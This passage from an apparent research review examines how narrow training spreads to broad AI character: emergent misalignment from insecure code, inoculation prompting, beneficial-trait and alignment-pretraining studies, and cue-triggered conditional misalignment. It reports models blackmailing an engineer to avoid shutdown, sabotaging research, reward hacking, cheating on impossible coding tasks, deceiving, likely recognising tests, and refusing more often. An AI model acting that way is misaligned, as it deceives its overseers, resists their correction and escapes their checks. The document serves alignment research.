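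These results contradict the strong form of the coverage thesis, which holds that a signal with narrow coverage trains only particular responses. The insecure-code training included no questions about history or medicine, yet it changed the model's answers to questions about both.

### Selecting a character

One explanation is that training selects among characters the model already represents. A model trained to predict text by and about many kinds of people can write in the voice of any of them. In the "persona selection model" that Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. An update to the Assistant's character then affects every conversation in which the Assistant speaks. In the mathematics of a single training step, the similarity K between a coding task and a medical question would be large because both answers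 depend on the weights that represent who is speaking.

A toy calculation shows how little training this might take. Suppose a model represents three characters and assigns each a starting probability. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that the character would have produced a training example, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Character | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Chance of a good answer in ordinary chat | Starting share | After three insecure programs | After three good chat answers as well |
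|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 100% | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Malicious | 90% | 10% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| Careful except in code | 90% | 100% | 0.1% | 9% | 99% |

Three insecure programs are enough to make the malicious character dominant. The character who is careful except in code explains them equally well, but it started out a tenth as probable. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule to a list of characters, so the calculation only shows that narrow examples can have a broad effect if the most readily available explanation for them is broad.

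Researchers have found some signs of such characters inside networks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of model activity that responds strongly to jailbreaks asking the model to play a persona. When the researchers artificially activated this pattern, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite work by Dupré la Tour, who found that training on bad advice suppresses features linked to helpful, explanatory answers, and that reactivating them restores good behaviour. So these features help cause the behaviour, though other mechanisms may also contribute to the spread.

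Le and colleagues based their personality training on a similar view of models as mixtures of personas. The training lowered Llama-3-8B's average failure rate on six collections of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%. The harm done by reversing the answers also fits this view. But the same statements helped Llama-2-7B-chat much less, where the GCG attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

### What a reward implies

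If training selects characters, its effect should depend on what an example implies about whoever produced it. Inoculation prompting uses this. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In the toy calculation, suppose the user asks for insecure code for a security class. The careful character would now write it as readily as the malicious one, so Bayes' rule leaves all three shares unchanged.

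MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in reinforcement learning, with a system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models still learned to hack but did not become broadly misaligned. The tasks and the hacking were much the same as before, so their range can't explain the difference. The prompt changed whether hacking went against what the user wanted.

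The framing seems to work best when it is present during training itself. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents before it learned to hack could protect it in the same way. The fine-tuning did not work, but inoculation prompting on the same base model did.

### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads as bad behaviour does. They described 15 traits (including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about what could go wrong, and fairness) and 12 domains (such as health, law, education and engineering). A language model combined a trait with a domain to write a realistic conversation in which good behaviour was difficult, and criteria for marking the answer.

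In one conversation, a user wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. This would require updating the robots' software while most of them are working. In a good answer, the assistant looks for a way to avoid the update. If it can't find one, it limits the update to a few robots that are charging, provides a way to reverse it, and says plainly that some risk remains.

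The researchers then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded answers that showed the relevant trait. On held-out conversations from the same collection, the standard model scored 0.406 on average and the other model scored 0.607.

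The more informative results came from 53 evaluations that other researchers or other teams at OpenAI had built independently, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The beneficial-trait model did better on 44 of them, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. After this correction, 30 improvements remained significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

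This doesn't yet show that a few situations are enough. Fifteen traits and 12 domains give 180 possible combinations, so the new data covered a wide range of situations despite being only 5% of the total.

### From health advice to honest coding

A narrower version of the experiment is a better test. The researchers replaced 5% of the standard data with conversations about health alone, again rewarding beneficial behaviour, and tested the model on 19 evaluations outside health. It scored better than the standard model on 17 of them, and 14 of these gains were significant after correction. It scored significantly worse on one. The mean gain was 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

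| Evaluation | Standard training | With health-only beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The effect also occurred in the opposite direction. A model whose 5% contained no health or science conversations still improved across ten evaluations of physical and mental health.

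A tendency towards candour could explain why training on health conversations reduced cheating on code, which patches can't easily explain. In one of the study's health conversations, a user asks whether a study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer retracts the claim instead of defending it. On an impossible coding task, the honest response is also to admit that there is no solution. The assistant that lost forty customer records faces a similar choice in the morning, and this kind of training might make it more likely to report the loss.

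Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests which look very different from the training data may still depend on some of the same underlying tendencies, so it is hard to say how new the test situations were. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis, since good behaviour in many settings may come from a small number of traits.

Their own measurements support this only moderately. They compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. So the evaluations seem to share something, but most of the variation lies outside that factor.

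### Other explanations for the gains

In a control experiment, OpenAI researchers trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the beneficial-trait model improved significantly on seven. Both runs used the same prompt distribution P(s), so coverage alone did not produce the gains, which depended on the reward R(s, a).

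More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement but not most of it. The beneficial-trait model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused, the beneficial-trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. Some of the larger gain may therefore depend on the model recognising a test, although the two sets of evaluations also measured different things.

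The beneficial-trait model was also better at programming, scoring 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with 23.4% for the standard model. There is no obvious reason why practice in fairness and caution should improve programming, so the two models may differ in more than their character, and this could be another cause of the results. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, not how much the results would vary if OpenAI repeated the training. The researchers say further work is needed to isolate the sources of the effects.

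### Resistance to harmful prompts and harmful training

A disposition should survive some pressure, so Jagadeesh and colleagues began conversations from five health evaluations with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser. The standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. When the instruction described a careful medical adviser instead, both models' scores rose by about 0.09. The training therefore made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it less responsive to prompts in general.

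They also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial-trait reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

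The harmful training damaged medical advice in both models, but the damage spread much less in the model with beneficial-trait training. That model seems to have learned to give bad medical advice without taking on a bad character. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long course of it might have had a similar effect. They also warn that if training can entrench a good character, it may be able to entrench a bad one.

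### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

Developers might also influence the Assistant's character before it starts answering users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Some mixtures included synthetic news stories, research papers and fiction about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the text. The researchers gave each model questions with an aligned and a misaligned option. The synthetic documents described scenarios similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from textbooks.

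| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI systems added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI systems added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had as strong an effect on the textbook questions as on the article questions. But the coverage was broad, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions. These documents described a very large number of situations but did not train the model to act in any of them. The misaligned documents had a weaker effect, which did not extend to the textbook questions.

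The advantage lasted through later training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between the initial training on text and the later training on behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones, and left a third as it was. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning.

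On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chat evaluations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one benchmark, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. In agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

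These results suggest that the documents affected how a model answers questions about fictional AI systems more than how it behaves. OpenAI's researchers propose that training on documents about alignment, of either kind, may make the subject more salient to the model. The two studies also differ in ways that could affect their results. OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of the later stages, while Tice and colleagues included it but didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

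### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic's work on blackmail compares training on test-like situations with training on reasons. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe attempts to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They measured how often the model took a harmful option in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

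| Added training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also explains its values | 3% |
| More examples with explanations (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

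The examples of good behaviour closely resembled the test but had only a small effect. The advice data resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the resulting model did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The last row of the table shows that the subject of the conversations was not enough on its own. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

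Kutasov and colleagues also report that when Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, another released model, which never trained on those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's training came closer to fixing its behavior in test-like situations than to giving it a broad disposition, and its good score made the remaining problem harder to see.

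In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a simpler demonstration that training situations do not determine what a model learns from them. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. They had already trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

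The same method reduced agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues had models read documents explaining the reasons behind a set of principles, then trained them on ordinary one-turn conversations. The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

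Breadth still helped in both projects. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training. Although the tools were of no use in the conversations, Claude improved faster on the blackmail-style tests. Li and colleagues increased the number of training conversations to as many as 80,000. For Qwen3-32B, conversations with written reasoning eventually worked about as well without the documents as with them.

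Li and colleagues also compared reasons with coverage directly. They took five rules and either explained the values behind them or divided them into many more specific rules, keeping the total length the same. Both changes reduced misalignment. With the five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. More specific rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%. A model may be able to use a reason to work out what to do in a case that no rule mentions.

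### When the effect stays local

Other training has failed to carry over even from chat to tool use. Safety training on chat-like prompts left MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model misaligned in agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in a commercial model, Claude 4. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier uses but not for agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model reduced agentic misalignment only slightly and soon stopped helping. More of the same data would probably not have closed the gap.

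Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a version of the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. The model had apparently learned the safe behavior as part of Claude's character, and it didn't always treat the agent in the story as Claude.

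Dubiński and colleagues show how a mixture of good and bad training can produce this kind of split. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea. For example, when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

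Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a stronger effect of the same kind. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was told to write its answers as a Python string, 25.0% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem either.

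The last column of the toy calculation gives a possible explanation. Good answers in ordinary chat are strong evidence against the malicious character but no evidence against the one who is careful except in code. Adding good chat examples therefore widens coverage and turns a broad bad trait into a conditional policy. To distinguish the careful character from the one who is careful except in code, developers would need examples of secure code.

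This may also explain why OpenAI's health training spread while the safety training of MacDiarmid and colleagues did not. Presumably little in OpenAI's standard data rewarded dishonesty outside health, so one honest character could fit all of it. In the other experiment, the model was rewarded first for hacking and then for good behaviour in chat, which fits a character who behaves well only in chat. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

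Inoculation prompting can leave a similar condition behind. Dubiński and colleagues found that after such training, the inoculation prompt itself triggered misalignment, and so did harmless prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic has used the method.

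### Average scores and rare failures

Better average scores could indicate a large drop in rare failures if they come from a tendency shared across situations. Suppose a model's readiness to behave well follows a bell curve across situations, and it misbehaves whenever its readiness is below zero. If the average is two standard deviations above zero, the model misbehaves in about 2.3% of situations. If training raises its readiness everywhere by one standard deviation, that rate falls to 0.13%, about 17 times lower. The same shift would reduce rarer and more extreme failures by an even larger factor.

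That inference fails if the model has a conditional policy. If one cue lowers its readiness by ten standard deviations, the model still misbehaves almost every time the cue appears, even after the same training. This can be hard to see in the average. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 contained the Python instruction, the 22.3% misalignment rate that Dubiński and colleagues measured would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

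OpenAI's results can't show which of these pictures is more accurate. A shared tendency would explain why health training improved so many different scores, and the resistance to harmful prompts suggests that the effect holds under some pressure. But no one searched for conditions under which the trained model still fails, as FAR.AI did with the defended Go programs. Many ordinary failures also remained. The health-only model scored 0.400 on the impossible coding tasks, and if that score is the share of attempts without cheating, it still cheated in 60% of them.

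Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic similarly say they can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful actions that their tests don't detect. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. A perfect score on the blackmail test would have been no evidence about most of these failures unless the same trait governed them all.
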